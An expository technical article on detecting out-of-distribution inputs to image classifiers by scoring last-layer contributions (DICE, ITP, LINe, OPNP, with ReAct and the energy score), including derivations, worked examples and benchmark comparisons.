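# Using neuron and weight contribution scores to detect out-of-distribution inputs

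## How a trained classifier can flag unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine-learning model differs in kind from the model's training data. Most work on the task concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Inputs of the kind the classifier trained on are called in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). In most tests, an OOD input is an image whose class is not on the list. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) writes in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that a model that cannot make a correct prediction should signal "I don't know". Most models in practical use have no such signal, so a separate detector has to supply it.

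One family of detectors measures how much each of the classifier's neurons or weights contributes to its outputs on familiar data. When scoring a new input, these detectors keep, remove, cap or compare those contributions. Nearly all of them use the network's last layer, a score, a threshold and a few standard test sets.

A classifier shouldn't reject every input that differs from its training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) separate covariate shift, which preserves the label (a cartoon cat is still a cat), from semantic shift, which introduces classes the model wasn't trained on, so none of its labels is correct. They also distinguish near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training classes, from far-OOD inputs, which clearly do not. The methods covered here mostly aim to detect semantic shift. Sun, Guo and Li (2021) state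 this aim explicitly in *ReAct*, and they expect the classifier to handle changes that leave the labels the same.

### Why the answer can be confident and wrong

For each class the network computes a raw output, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. With f_c(x) for the logit of class c on input x,

p_c(x) = exp f_c(x) / Σ_j exp f_j(x).

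These probabilities sum to one across the known classes for every input, so there is no "none of the above" option (*Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models*, 2025).

A network could still indicate uncertainty by spreading the probability evenly across the classes, but it often doesn't, partly because softmax exponentiates the logits. In a two-class problem, a logit lead of 5 gives the leading class a probability above 99%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%.

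Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a more general result for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As an input is multiplied by an ever larger factor, it eventually stays in one region. In almost every direction, the logits there grow at different rates, so the gap between the largest and the rest widens without limit and the top probability tends to 1. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have an upper bound.

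Li and colleagues' argument is more accurate for ordinary photographs. Training rewards a classifier only for features that separate its classes. If an airplane has a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, a cat-dog classifier can confidently label it a cat or a dog, even though it looks like neither. Li and colleagues trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and a detector based on distances between features did barely better than chance.

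Some researchers conclude that detecting out-of-distribution inputs with a supervised classifier is misconceived. Users of these detectors do not need to accept a conclusion that strong, and the researchers grant that the methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. But the classifier's features do limit what these methods, including contribution methods, can detect. If the last layer receives nearly the same features from a dog as from a cat, reweighting those features cannot recover the missing difference.

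### The last layer as a sum of contributions

Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, a paper on scoring inputs with a selected subset of weights, write the last layer as

f(x) = Wᵀh(x) + b.

Here h(x) is the feature vector, a list of m numbers that the earlier layers compute from the input. Each coordinate is a neuron, and its value is that neuron's activation. The matrix W holds one weight for every pair of neuron and class, and b holds one constant, the bias, for every class. For a single class c the formula becomes

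f_c(x) = w_1c h_1(x) + w_2c h_2(x) + … + w_mc h_m(x) + b_c.

A contribution is the product of a weight and an activation, which is the part of the logit that comes through that weight. Suppose three neurons have activations 2, 0 and 1, their weights to some class are 1.5, 4 and −0.5, and the bias is 0.2. The contributions are 3, 0 and −0.5, and the logit is 2.7. The neuron with the largest weight adds nothing because it is inactive. Contributions of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 would give the same logit.

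A logit is a sum of contributions from many neurons, so it doesn't show how much each neuron contributed. A familiar and an unfamiliar image can have equal logits produced by quite different neurons, and contribution methods try to use that difference to tell the images apart. The ResNet-50 network that many of these papers use for ImageNet has 2,048 neurons in its feature vector and 1,000 classes, so about two million contributions per image are summed into 1,000 logits.

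### From logits to a decision

A detector needs a single number for each input. The oldest choice is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest of the p_c(x). Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline after finding that MSP tends to be lower for OOD inputs than for correctly classified ID inputs, even though softmax probabilities are misleading measures of confidence.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced it with the energy score:

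S(x) = log Σ_c exp f_c(x).

The energy itself is the negative of this sum and is lower for familiar inputs. Detection papers usually flip the sign so that a higher score means a more familiar input.

The logarithm of the MSP equals the largest logit minus the energy score, so the MSP depends only on the gaps between logits, while the energy score also depends on their overall level. For example, an input with logits 10, 2 and 1 and another with logits 5, −3 and −4 both have a top probability of 99.95%, but their energy scores are about 10 and 5. Liu and colleagues show a similar pair of real inputs, a familiar image and a photographed house number, with top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 and energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

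They also argue that energy tracks the probability density of the data, which MSP does not. This claim calls for some caution because the usual training loss depends on the logits only through the softmax. Adding the same amount to every logit of an input therefore changes its energy score but not the loss. Training may well raise the energy score on familiar data, as they argue, but the loss does not determine the score's level. Any score that uses only the logits also misses OOD inputs whose logits indicate a confident prediction, as *CORE* (2026) describes.

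A threshold λ turns the score into a decision. The detector accepts x as familiar if S(x) ≥ λ and rejects it otherwise. Setting λ requires no OOD data, since one can simply choose the value that accepts 95% of a set of ID inputs. The two usual measures of success then come from counting. Suppose a detector with such a threshold processes 20 ID images and 10 OOD images:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
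| ID images | 19 | 1 |
| OOD images | 3 | 7 |

FPR95 is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, where "positive" means "accepted as familiar". It is the share of OOD inputs accepted at this threshold, here 3 out of 10, or 30%, and lower is better. AUROC needs no threshold. It is the share of pairs of one ID and one OOD image in which the ID image has the higher score, so higher is better. There are 200 such pairs here, and if the ID image scores higher in 184 of them, AUROC is 92%. Random scores give an AUROC of 50% and an FPR95 of about 95%, so an FPR95 in the nineties is close to chance.

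Switching to a different detection score can improve FPR95 but worsen AUROC. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, Liu and colleagues reduced the average FPR95 over six test sets from 51.04% with MSP to 33.01% with energy. On one of the six, a collection of textures, FPR95 improved from 59.28% to 52.79%, but AUROC worsened from 88.50% to 85.22%.

### The two older test suites

Those six sets make up the smaller of two suites common in this literature. The ID data are CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which contain 32-by-32-pixel colour images in 10 and 100 classes respectively. Each has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. The OOD images come from Textures, SVHN (house numbers) and four sets of scenes (Places365, LSUN-Crop, LSUN-Resize and iSUN). Papers commonly report the average result over all six.

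Such averages can be compared across papers only when the network is the same. For the plain energy score on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues report an FPR95 of 33.01% with a WideResNet, Sun and colleagues report 35.60% with a ResNet-18, and Sun and Li report 26.55% with a DenseNet-101. This spread is as large as many of the improvements reported for new methods.

Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, assembled the larger suite because they doubted that results on small images would transfer. They based this doubt on the MSP baseline, whose FPR95 rose from 17.34% to 76.94% as they increased the number of ImageNet classes from 50 to 1,000. The ID data are ImageNet-1k, whose 1,000 classes are everyday objects and animals. For OOD data, they chose 110 plant classes from iNaturalist, 50 nature-related classes from the scene collection SUN and 50 classes from Places, sampled 10,000 images from each source,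 and added all 5,640 images from Textures.

The classes in these OOD test sets were picked by hand to avoid overlap with ImageNet, but many images still contain ImageNet objects. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of several OOD sets and found objects from ImageNet classes in 59.5% of the clear cases from Places, 25.6% from Textures and 2.5% from the iNaturalist plants. Some overlaps came from the categories themselves (Places has "hayfield", ImageNet has "hay"), while others were accidental, such as a zebra in the "striped" texture class. They did not survey SUN, but the SUN classes listed by Sun and colleagues also include hayfield, cornfield and ocean, so SUN probably overlaps with ImageNet too.

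This contamination penalises a detector for correctly recognising the zebra, and would give even a perfect detector an FPR95 well above zero. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images, measured error rates fell by different amounts for different detectors, so small gaps between methods on Places or Textures mean little. The suite is still used, for instance in *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) and *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), alongside newer collections such as the OpenOOD benchmark.

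### Changing the score without changing the classifier

Most methods in this family are post hoc, meaning they work on a network that has already been trained. Many of them alter weights or activations in the last layer, but this need not harm the classifier because the alteration affects only the detection score. The network computes h(x) once, and an altered copy of the last layer turns it into the score. If the input passes the threshold, the original last layer supplies the label. Sun and Li point out that this guarantees identical classification accuracy with very little extra computation. The guarantee covers only the labels, so a system that acts on the detector will still reject about 5% of familiar inputs at the usual threshold, including some that it would have classified correctly.

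ReAct, the method of Sun and colleagues, is the simplest example, and several later methods build on it. They observed that OOD images tend to produce unusually large activations in some neurons, which inflate the logits. ReAct therefore replaces every activation in the feature vector above a limit c with c, then computes the energy score from the result. They set c so that 90% of activations on ID data fall below it. On the ImageNet suite with a ResNet-50, the average FPR95 dropped from 58.41% to 31.43%. Classifying with the clipped features would lower accuracy from 75.08% to 73.75%, but the original activations can still be used for classification, which avoids this loss.

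The cause of the large activations is only partly understood. Sun and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations using averages and variances recorded on the training data. When they recomputed those statistics on a batch of OOD images, the activations became more stable and AUROC on iNaturalist rose from 89.95% to 99.59%, compared with 96.22% for ReAct. This works only as a diagnosis because it requires a batch already known to be OOD. Batch normalisation also cannot be the whole explanation, since networks with two other kinds of normalisation showed similarly erratic activations, and clipping helped there too.

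ReAct caps every neuron's activation at the same limit, regardless of the weights that follow. It treats a large activation the same way whether it feeds a strong weight or one close to zero. Contribution scores combine activation and weight, so they can distinguish the two cases.

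## How the contribution of a neuron or weight is measured

A contribution is calculated for a single image, so to decide which weights matter for ID data in general, a detector has to summarise the contributions from many ID images in one number per weight or per neuron. DICE, ITP, LINe and OPNP each do this differently. In the last layer, all four scores are determined by the weight, the neuron's average activation and the choice of images to average over, even though two of the scores are defined using gradients.

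Let A_i be the average activation of neuron i over all ID images, and A_ic its average over the images of class c only. The final activations of a ResNet-50 are averages of ReLU outputs, so they are never negative and can't cancel each other out in either average.

### Weight times activation

DICE, short for Directed Sparsification, is the most direct. Sun and Li average each weight's contribution over the ID data:

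V_ic = average over x of w_ic h_i(x) = w_ic A_i.

The second equality holds because the weight is the same for every image, so it can be factored out of the average. For ImageNet, the table V has about two million entries, but computing them takes only 2,048 averages, one per neuron. If activations are never negative, each entry has the same sign as its weight, so the negative weights rank at the bottom.

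The average runs over images of every class, which puts specialised neurons at a disadvantage. If a neuron has activation 10 on one ImageNet class and 0 on the other 999, its A_i is 0.01. A neuron with activation 0.05 on every image has an A_i five times as large, so with equal weights DICE ranks it higher, even for the class that the specialised neuron detects.

Xu and Yang (2025), in *ITP*, short for Instance-aware Test Pruning, start from removal instead. They define the contribution of any parameter θ to class k as the change in that class's logit when θ becomes zero:

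c_k(x; θ) = f_k(x) − f_k(x with θ = 0).

This definition applies anywhere in the network, but in the last layer it gives nothing new. Setting w_ic to zero deletes the term w_ic h_i(x) from the logit of class c and leaves the other logits alone, so the contribution is again weight times activation. ITP differs from DICE in the averaging. Each last-layer weight leads to one class, and Xu and Yang use only that class's training images:

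μ_ic = w_ic A_ic.

They also record the standard deviation σ_ic of the contribution over the same images. One can then express a new image's contribution as a z-score, (w_ic h_i(x) − μ_ic) / σ_ic, which is the number of standard deviations it lies above the class average. Since σ_ic is the size of the weight times the standard deviation of the activation, the size of the weight cancels. The result equals the z-score of the activation within the class, with its sign flipped if the weight is negative.

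Xu and Yang treat the contributions as roughly Gaussian and support this with histograms. However, they drew those histograms from activations before the ReLU, which can be negative. The last layer's inputs cannot be negative, so a neuron that is inactive on most images of a class cannot have a Gaussian distribution there. The z-score is still a usable scale, but a z-score of 1.5 may not mark the top 7% of contributions the way it would in a Gaussian distribution.

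### The Shapley value and LINe

Ahn, Park and Kim (2023), in *LINe*, short for Leveraging Important Neurons, score neurons before weights. For an image x of class c, their score for neuron i is the absolute change in the output when the neuron's activation becomes zero, which they compute as activation times gradient:

s_i(x) = |h_i(x) · ∂f(x)/∂h_i|.

The neuron's contribution to class c, here called L_ic, is the average of s_i over the training images of that class. Ahn and colleagues present it as an approximate Shapley value and argue that it measures importance more accurately than DICE does.

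The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's reward among its members. Let N be a set of n neurons and v(S) the output when only the neurons in S are present. The Shapley value of neuron i is

φ_i = (1/n) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / B(n−1, |S|),

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and B(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets with |S| members. Equivalently, one adds the neurons one at a time in a random order, notes how much the output changes when neuron i joins, and averages over all orders.

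Ghorbani and Zou (2020) explain in *Neuron Shapley* that the Shapley formula is the only way to divide the whole output among neurons that meets three desirable conditions. A neuron that never makes a difference gets nothing, interchangeable neurons get equal shares, and when one output is the sum of two others, each neuron's share of it is the sum of its shares of those two.

The formula has 2^(n−1) terms, far too many to compute for 2,048 neurons. In a linear last layer, however, the answer is immediate. Take v(S) to be the logit of class c with all absent neurons set to zero:

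v(S) = b_c + Σ_{j in S} w_jc h_j(x).

When neuron i joins, it adds one term to this sum, so

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = w_ic h_i(x)

whatever S is. The Shapley value is an average of these differences: the B(n−1, s) sets of each size s have a total weight of 1/n, and s takes n values, from 0 to n−1. An average of identical numbers is that number, so φ_i = w_ic h_i(x), exactly.

In the earlier example, with contributions 3, 0 and −0.5 and a bias of 0.2, the first neuron raises the logit by 3 whether it joins first (from 0.2 to 3.2) or last (from −0.3 to 2.7).

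DICE therefore already averages exact Shapley values. How LINe's score relates to them depends on which output LINe differentiates, and the paper's notation leaves this open. Ahn and colleagues define f as the vector of all class outputs, but the formula needs a single number. The logit of the image's class is the most likely choice. They describe the score as a neuron's contribution to a class, and they took the formula from Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, who consider a network with one output that is linear in the last activations. The gradient of the class logit with respect to h_i is simply w_ic. If that is the output, then for non-negative activations

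L_ic = |w_ic| A_ic.

On this reading, LINe's neuron score differs from DICE's only in taking the absolute value and averaging per class. It differs from ITP's mean only in taking the absolute value. The Shapley value adds no accuracy, because weight times activation was already exact. If LINe detects OOD inputs better than DICE, the improvement must come from one of those two differences or another part of the method.

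Using the energy score as the output would hardly change the contribution scores for an image that the network confidently places in class c, because the gradient of the energy score with respect to h_i is Σ_k p_k w_ik, which is close to w_ic for such an image. The gradient of the usual training loss is close to zero for the same image, and using it could produce a quite different ranking.

One of Ahn and colleagues' checks fits the class-logit reading. They replaced activation times gradient with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient as the activation grows from zero to its actual value. Precomputation took almost 11 times as long, and FPR95 and AUROC were identical to two decimals on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. A logit has the same gradient all along that path, so the results should agree. They also report that the contribution values differed, though the order of the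 top neurons did not. With a logit, the values could differ only because the integrated version has no absolute value or because of numerical error, so the check isn't quite conclusive.

The identity also depends on what it means for a neuron to be absent. Khakzar and colleagues argue that zero is the right value in a ReLU network, because zero activation means the neuron's feature is missing from the image. Ghorbani and Zou instead hold an absent unit at its mean output over a set of validation images. Applied to the last layer, with the mean taken over the ID data, that choice would change the Shapley value to w_ic (h_i(x) − A_i). Its average over all ID images is zero for every weight, so DICE could not use it to rank weights. Its average over one class, w_ic (A_ic − A_i), would still be informative because it would favour neurons that are more active on that class than elsewhere, which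 a zero baseline doesn't do.

### What the absolute value discards

A neuron with an average activation of 1 on cats and a weight of −0.5 to the class "cat" lowers the cat logit by 0.5 on a typical cat. DICE and ITP use signed scores, so they rank this neuron below every neuron that raises the logit. LINe uses the absolute value, which measures the size of the effect regardless of direction, so it gives the neuron a score of 0.5 and ranks it above one that raises the logit by 0.3.

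Per-class averaging limits the effect of taking the absolute value. A neuron that responds to wheels may have a large negative weight to "cat", but if it is rarely active on cat images, its A_ic is near zero and so is its LINe score. The absolute value matters mainly for neurons that are active on a class's own images and still lower its logit.

LINe ignores a weight's sign when it selects neurons but uses the sign when it scores weights. For an image that the network assigns to class c, Ahn and colleagues score the weight from neuron i to class k as L_ic w_ik, the neuron's score times the weight. If k is the assigned class and the class-logit reading is right, this equals |w_ic| w_ic A_ic, so the weight is squared but keeps its original sign. Large weights therefore count for more than they do in DICE, and negative weights again rank lowest.

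Sun and Li found that DICE performs worse when it keeps the most negative contributions along with the most positive ones, which is roughly what a ranking by absolute value would select. FPR95 rose from 20.83% to 24.25% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.72% to 59.93% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, keeping the weights of largest magnitude gave an FPR95 of 52.81%, compared with 34.75% for DICE. Sun and Li attribute this gap to the large negative weights that survive magnitude pruning. The ImageNet comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of sign, because magnitude pruning also ignores the activations. Both comparisons use weights chosen without per-class averaging, so keeping strongly negative contributions probably does less harm in LINe.

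### Sensitivity of the energy

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Parameter and Neuron Pruning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, or OPNP, measure something else: how strongly the energy responds to a small change in a weight. The energy E(x) is the energy score with its sign reversed, and the sensitivity of a weight is the average size of the energy's gradient with respect to that weight,

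M_ic = average over x of |∂E(x)/∂w_ic|.

Chen and colleagues obtain the gradients by automatic differentiation, but for the last layer one can derive them by hand from these definitions. The weight w_ic affects only the logit f_c(x), and the derivative of that logit with respect to the weight is h_i(x). The derivative of the energy with respect to the logit is −exp f_c(x) / Σ_k exp f_k(x), which is minus the softmax probability p_c(x). By the chain rule,

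∂E(x)/∂w_ic = −p_c(x) h_i(x),

and therefore

M_ic = average over x of p_c(x) |h_i(x)|.

This expression does not include the weight's own value, which affects the result only through p_c(x). Suppose an image gives a neuron an activation of 2 and a class a probability of 0.9. The weight between them then has a sensitivity of 1.8 whether its value is 3 or 0.01, but removing it would lower the class's logit by 6 in the first case and by 0.02 in the second.

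Sensitivity describes the effect of changing each weight by the same small amount, while contribution describes the effect of deleting it. By the definition of the logit, the drop in a logit after pruning is exactly the sum of w_ic h_i(x) over the pruned weights. Chen and colleagues instead estimate the drop as a sum of terms that each multiply sensitivity, weight size and activation. Because the exact drop has no sensitivity factor, low sensitivity on ID data doesn't guarantee that deleting a weight has a small effect on a new image.

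For a neuron, Chen and colleagues average the sensitivities of its weights to all K classes:

O_i = (1/K) Σ_c M_ic.

Substituting the formula for M_ic gives the average over x of |h_i(x)| Σ_c p_c(x), divided by K. The probabilities sum to one, so

O_i = (1/K) × average over x of |h_i(x)|.

OPNP thus ranks neurons by mean absolute activation. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, O_i is A_i divided by 1,000 and doesn't depend on the last layer's weights or probabilities. The other architecture that Chen and colleagues tested, a vision transformer, has no ReLU before the last layer, so its activations can be negative and the absolute value is needed.

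The weight sensitivities also have a simple approximation. If the network classifies its training images correctly and confidently, p_c(x) is near one on images of class c and near zero on the rest. With K equally common classes and non-negative activations, M_ic is then roughly A_ic / K. The most sensitive weights connect a neuron to the classes whose images activate it most. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that deleting the most sensitive 1% of a ResNet-50's weights lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.13% to 71.60%, whereas deleting the least sensitive 40% lowered it only to 75.06%.

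An invented example shows how much the choice of measure can matter. There are ten equally common classes, one of them "cat", and the network is always right and fully confident. Three neurons have the following weights and activations:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight to "cat" | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Activation on cats | 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Activation on other classes | 0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
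| DICE: weight × overall average | 0.2 | 0.6 | −1.1 |
| ITP: weight × average on cats | 2 | 0.6 | −1.1 |
| LINe: size of weight × average on cats | 2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| OPNP: average on cats ÷ 10 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

Each measure ranks the neurons in a different order. Neuron 1 is the only one that distinguishes cats from anything else, but DICE ranks it in the middle and OPNP ranks it last.

### Layers before the last

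These short formulas depend on the last layer being linear. In earlier layers, the signal passes through later ReLU units, and the effect of one neuron can depend on another. Suppose a later unit outputs ReLU(a + b − 1), and neurons a and b both have activation 1. The output is 1, and removing either neuron reduces it to 0, so removal gives each neuron a contribution of 1. Activation times gradient gives the same result, and with either method the two neurons' contributions add up to twice the output. The Shapley value averages over both orders in which the neurons can be added. The first neuron added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each receives 0.5.

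Ghorbani and Zou designed Neuron Shapley to account for such interactions across a whole network. They score the filters of a convolutional network, each of which produces one map of activations. Here v(S) is the network's performance, for example its accuracy, when only the filters in S work normally. They describe a case where the network performs well if two neurons are both present or both absent, but worse if only one is present. Removing either neuron alone would make it look essential, although removing both does not reduce performance.

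Calculating the values exactly is infeasible because the Inception-v3 network has 17,216 filters before its logit layer, and the number of possible subsets has more than 5,000 digits. Ghorbani and Zou instead estimate the values by sampling random orders of the filters. To reduce computation, they treat marginal contributions as zero once so few filters remain that the network no longer functions. They also use a bandit algorithm, a standard technique for deciding which uncertain option to sample next, to concentrate the sampling on filters that might or might not belong to the top 100. On a face classifier with 2,976 filters, most filters needed fewer than 10,000 samples with this method, compared with around 100,000 with plain sampling. The two sets of estimates had a rank correlation of 0.988.

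Disabling the 10 highest-ranked filters lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and disabling the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Disabling 20 random filters did not change its accuracy.

Khakzar and colleagues use an approximation that takes less computation because it considers one layer at a time. They apply integrated gradients with 50 steps and a baseline of zero, so the contributions in each layer add up to the change in output when the whole layer is set to zero. Ghorbani and Zou object that such scores miss interactions between neurons in different layers.

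Khakzar and colleagues also studied another problem with finding important neurons by removing others while keeping the output unchanged. Removing a neuron can activate a later neuron that was inactive on the original image. They built a greedy pruning algorithm to show this and ran it on a VGG-16 network with ImageNet images. About 69% of the neurons in its top 10% had originally been inactive. Contribution scores avoid the problem because they give inactive neurons a score of zero. The problem also cannot arise among the neurons feeding the last layer, because removing one doesn't change the activations of the others.

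Extending sensitivity to other layers is difficult because its scale differs between layers. Chen and colleagues found that the average sensitivity in the last layer of a ResNet-50 was less than a tenth of that in the early convolutional layers, so a single threshold for the whole network makes little sense. Pruning an earlier layer alone also worked less well than pruning the last layer. The best of the four earlier layers they tried gave an FPR95 of 37.06% on the SUN scenes, compared with 18.50% for the last layer.

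### Data and computing time

The papers on all four detectors use the full ImageNet training set, about 1.28 million images, to estimate their scores in the main experiments. Xu and Yang also estimated the scores for ITP from random subsets and found that 30 images per class, or 30,000 in total, nearly matched the full-data result. With only two images per class, ITP's average FPR95 was about 29%, compared with 22.51% with the full data and 58.41% for the plain energy score.

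OPNP also needs little data. When Chen and colleagues estimated weight sensitivities from 1% of the training images and pruned only weights, FPR95 on SUN was 32.57%, compared with 30.40% using all the images and 59.3% without pruning. On Places, the figures were 42.30%, 40.76% and 64.9%. Someone who has downloaded a network without its training set could therefore estimate the scores from a modest collection of similar images. These images need class labels for ITP and LINe, which average within classes, but not for DICE and OPNP.

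The reported computing times differ much more than one would expect from the formulas. On ImageNet, Xu and Yang measured 0.24 hours of preprocessing for ITP, 7.3 hours for LINe and 8.8 hours for OPNP. With 30 images per class, ITP took about 26 seconds. Xu and Yang point out that LINe and OPNP do not process images in batches and that both require backpropagation, which computes gradients in a backward pass through the network.

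That is true of the implementations they timed, but the last-layer formulas require neither. OPNP's sensitivities can be computed from the activations and class probabilities, which an ordinary forward pass produces in batches. If LINe differentiates the class logit, its scores need only the activations and the stored weights. Implementations based on these formulas should take about as long as ITP, so the gap of seven or eight hours is a poor reason to prefer one measure over another.

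## Keeping only the weights that contribute most

DICE deletes the last-layer weights with the lowest average contributions and computes the energy score from the rest. Sun and Li got the idea from plotting individual contributions in a CIFAR-10 classifier. Only some neurons contributed to the airplane logit on airplane images, but many others also contributed on house numbers from SVHN, by amounts that varied widely from image to image. Sun and Li regard these extra contributions as noise that a detection score doesn't need to include.

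### From the contribution table to a score

DICE ranks all the entries of the table V, the average contributions w_ic A_i, in a single list, whatever class they belong to, and picks the k largest. The mask M has a one in those k places and a zero everywhere else. With m neurons and C classes, the fraction of weights that the mask removes is

p = 1 − k / (mC).

For a test image x, the masked last layer gives the logits

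f_c^DICE(x) = Σ_i M_ic w_ic h_i(x) + b_c.

The detection score is the energy score of these logits. DICE uses the same mask for every test image. *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.dice*, from the Python OOD detection library pytorch-ood, implements this in a few lines. It finds one quantile of the whole table V, sets to zero every weight whose entry in V is at or below that quantile, and leaves the biases unchanged.

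Sun and Li chose p by testing six values between 0.1 and 0.99 on images of random noise, so they needed no real OOD data. They settled on 0.9 for both CIFAR datasets and 0.7 for ImageNet. Their CIFAR network, a DenseNet-101, has 342 neurons feeding the last layer, so on CIFAR-10 the mask keeps 342 of that layer's 3,420 weights. On ImageNet it keeps about 614,000 of two million.

When activations are non-negative, masking removes the negative weights first. Once p exceeds their share of the layer's weights, none remain, so no masked logit can fall below its bias and the score reflects only evidence for each class.

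### A worked example

Consider a classifier with four neurons, two classes and no biases. Half of the ID images belong to class A and have activations (3, 0, 0.2, 0.2). The other half belong to class B and have activations (0, 3, 0.2, 0.2).

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight to A | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weight to B | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average activation | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
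| Average contribution to A | 3 | −1.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Average contribution to B | −1.5 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

With k = 2, DICE keeps the weight from neuron 1 to A and the weight from neuron 2 to B.

With all eight weights, a class A image has a logit of 6 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 6.3 for A and −3 + 0.1 + 0.2 = −2.7 for B. Its energy score is log(e^6.3 + e^−2.7) = 6.30. With the mask, the logits are 6 and 0, and the score is only slightly lower, at 6.00.

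An OOD image with activations (1, 1, 3, 3) excites neurons 3 and 4 much more than any ID image does. Its full logits are both 5.5, so its energy score is 5.5 + log 2 = 6.19, barely below the class A image's. The mask reduces both logits to 2 and the score to 2.69. A threshold of 5 would now easily separate the two images.

The next table adds two more OOD images and two milder masks:

| Activations | All 8 weights | Top 6 | Top 4 | Top 2 |
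|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0.2, 0.2), class A | 6.30 | 6.30 | 6.20 | 6.00 |
| (1, 1, 3, 3), OOD | 6.19 | 7.19 | 5.69 | 2.69 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0), OOD | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| (3, 3, 0.2, 0.2), OOD | 3.99 | 6.99 | 6.89 | 6.69 |

The image with activations (4, 0, 0, 0) scores 8.0 under every mask, because its whole logit for A comes through the weight that DICE ranks highest. A fixed mask therefore can't detect it, but a test of each image's own contributions, such as the one in ITP, can.

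The mask makes detection worse for the image with activations (3, 3, 0.2, 0.2), which has the strong features of both classes. This combination never occurs in the ID data. The full classifier gives the image a low score because each strong feature has a negative weight for the other class. DICE removes these two weights, so the image scores higher than the familiar one.

Xu and Yang (2026), in *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, see cases like (4, 0, 0, 0) as the main problem. They found the same pattern as Sun and Li in a ResNet-18, where a few weights supplied most of the airplane logit, but drew the opposite conclusion. Because an OOD image that happens to excite those few weights gets a confident label, they retrain the classifier with a cap on each contribution to spread the evidence over more weights. This raised the energy score's average AUROC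 on near-OOD images from 87.58% to 91.57% on CIFAR-10, but made almost no difference on a 200-class subset of ImageNet (82.50% and 82.52%).

The two views are compatible. When a classifier relies on few weights, DICE can delete the rest with little loss, but it also cannot detect an out-of-distribution image that produces large contributions through the weights it keeps.

### Results against the plain energy score

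Sun and Li compared DICE with the energy score of the same networks on the two older test suites:

| ID data | FPR95, energy | FPR95, DICE | AUROC, energy | AUROC, DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26.55% | 20.83% | 94.57% | 95.24% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.45% | 49.72% | 81.19% | 87.23% |
| ImageNet | 58.41% | 34.75% | 86.17% | 90.77% |

The improvement is smallest on CIFAR-10, where the energy score already did well. Over five runs, the standard deviation of DICE's FPR95 was 1.58 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.69 points on CIFAR-100, so all these differences are larger than the variation between runs. But in *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark with a common protocol for all methods, DICE does worse than the plain energy score on CIFAR-10.

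On ImageNet, DICE lowered FPR95 on all four OOD sets. The largest drop was on the iNaturalist plants, from 55.72% to 25.63%, and the smallest was on the contaminated Places set, from 64.92% to 46.49%.

ReAct still had the better average FPR95 on ImageNet, 31.43%. It beat DICE on the plants and both scene collections but did much worse on Textures, at 47.30% against 31.72%. Clipping the activations and masking the weights together lowered the average to 27.25%, so each seems to remove some errors that the other leaves. The combination was less useful on CIFAR-100, where it left FPR95 almost unchanged at 49.57% and lowered AUROC from 87.23% to 85.07%.

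### Which weights matter

Any mask makes the last layer sparser, so DICE's improvement might have come from sparsity alone. Sun and Li tested this by keeping the same number of weights but choosing them differently. The FPR95 figures were:

| Weights kept | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26.55% | 68.45% | 58.41% |
| Highest contribution (DICE) | 20.83% | 49.72% | 34.75% |
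| Largest magnitude | 24.25% | 59.93% | 52.81% |
| Random | 62.12% | 77.48% | 76.28% |
| Lowest contribution | 91.87% | 99.70% | not given |

Selecting weights at random was much worse than using no mask, so sparsity by itself does not help. On CIFAR-100, the lowest-contribution mask was worse than a random score.

Magnitude pruning improved on the full layer everywhere, but by less than DICE. The CIFAR figures in that row may come from an experiment that Sun and Li reported under two names. Their detailed tables list the figures under magnitude pruning, but their test of selection rules gives exactly the same averages for a mask that keeps both the highest and the lowest contributions. These rules are different, since only the second uses the activations.

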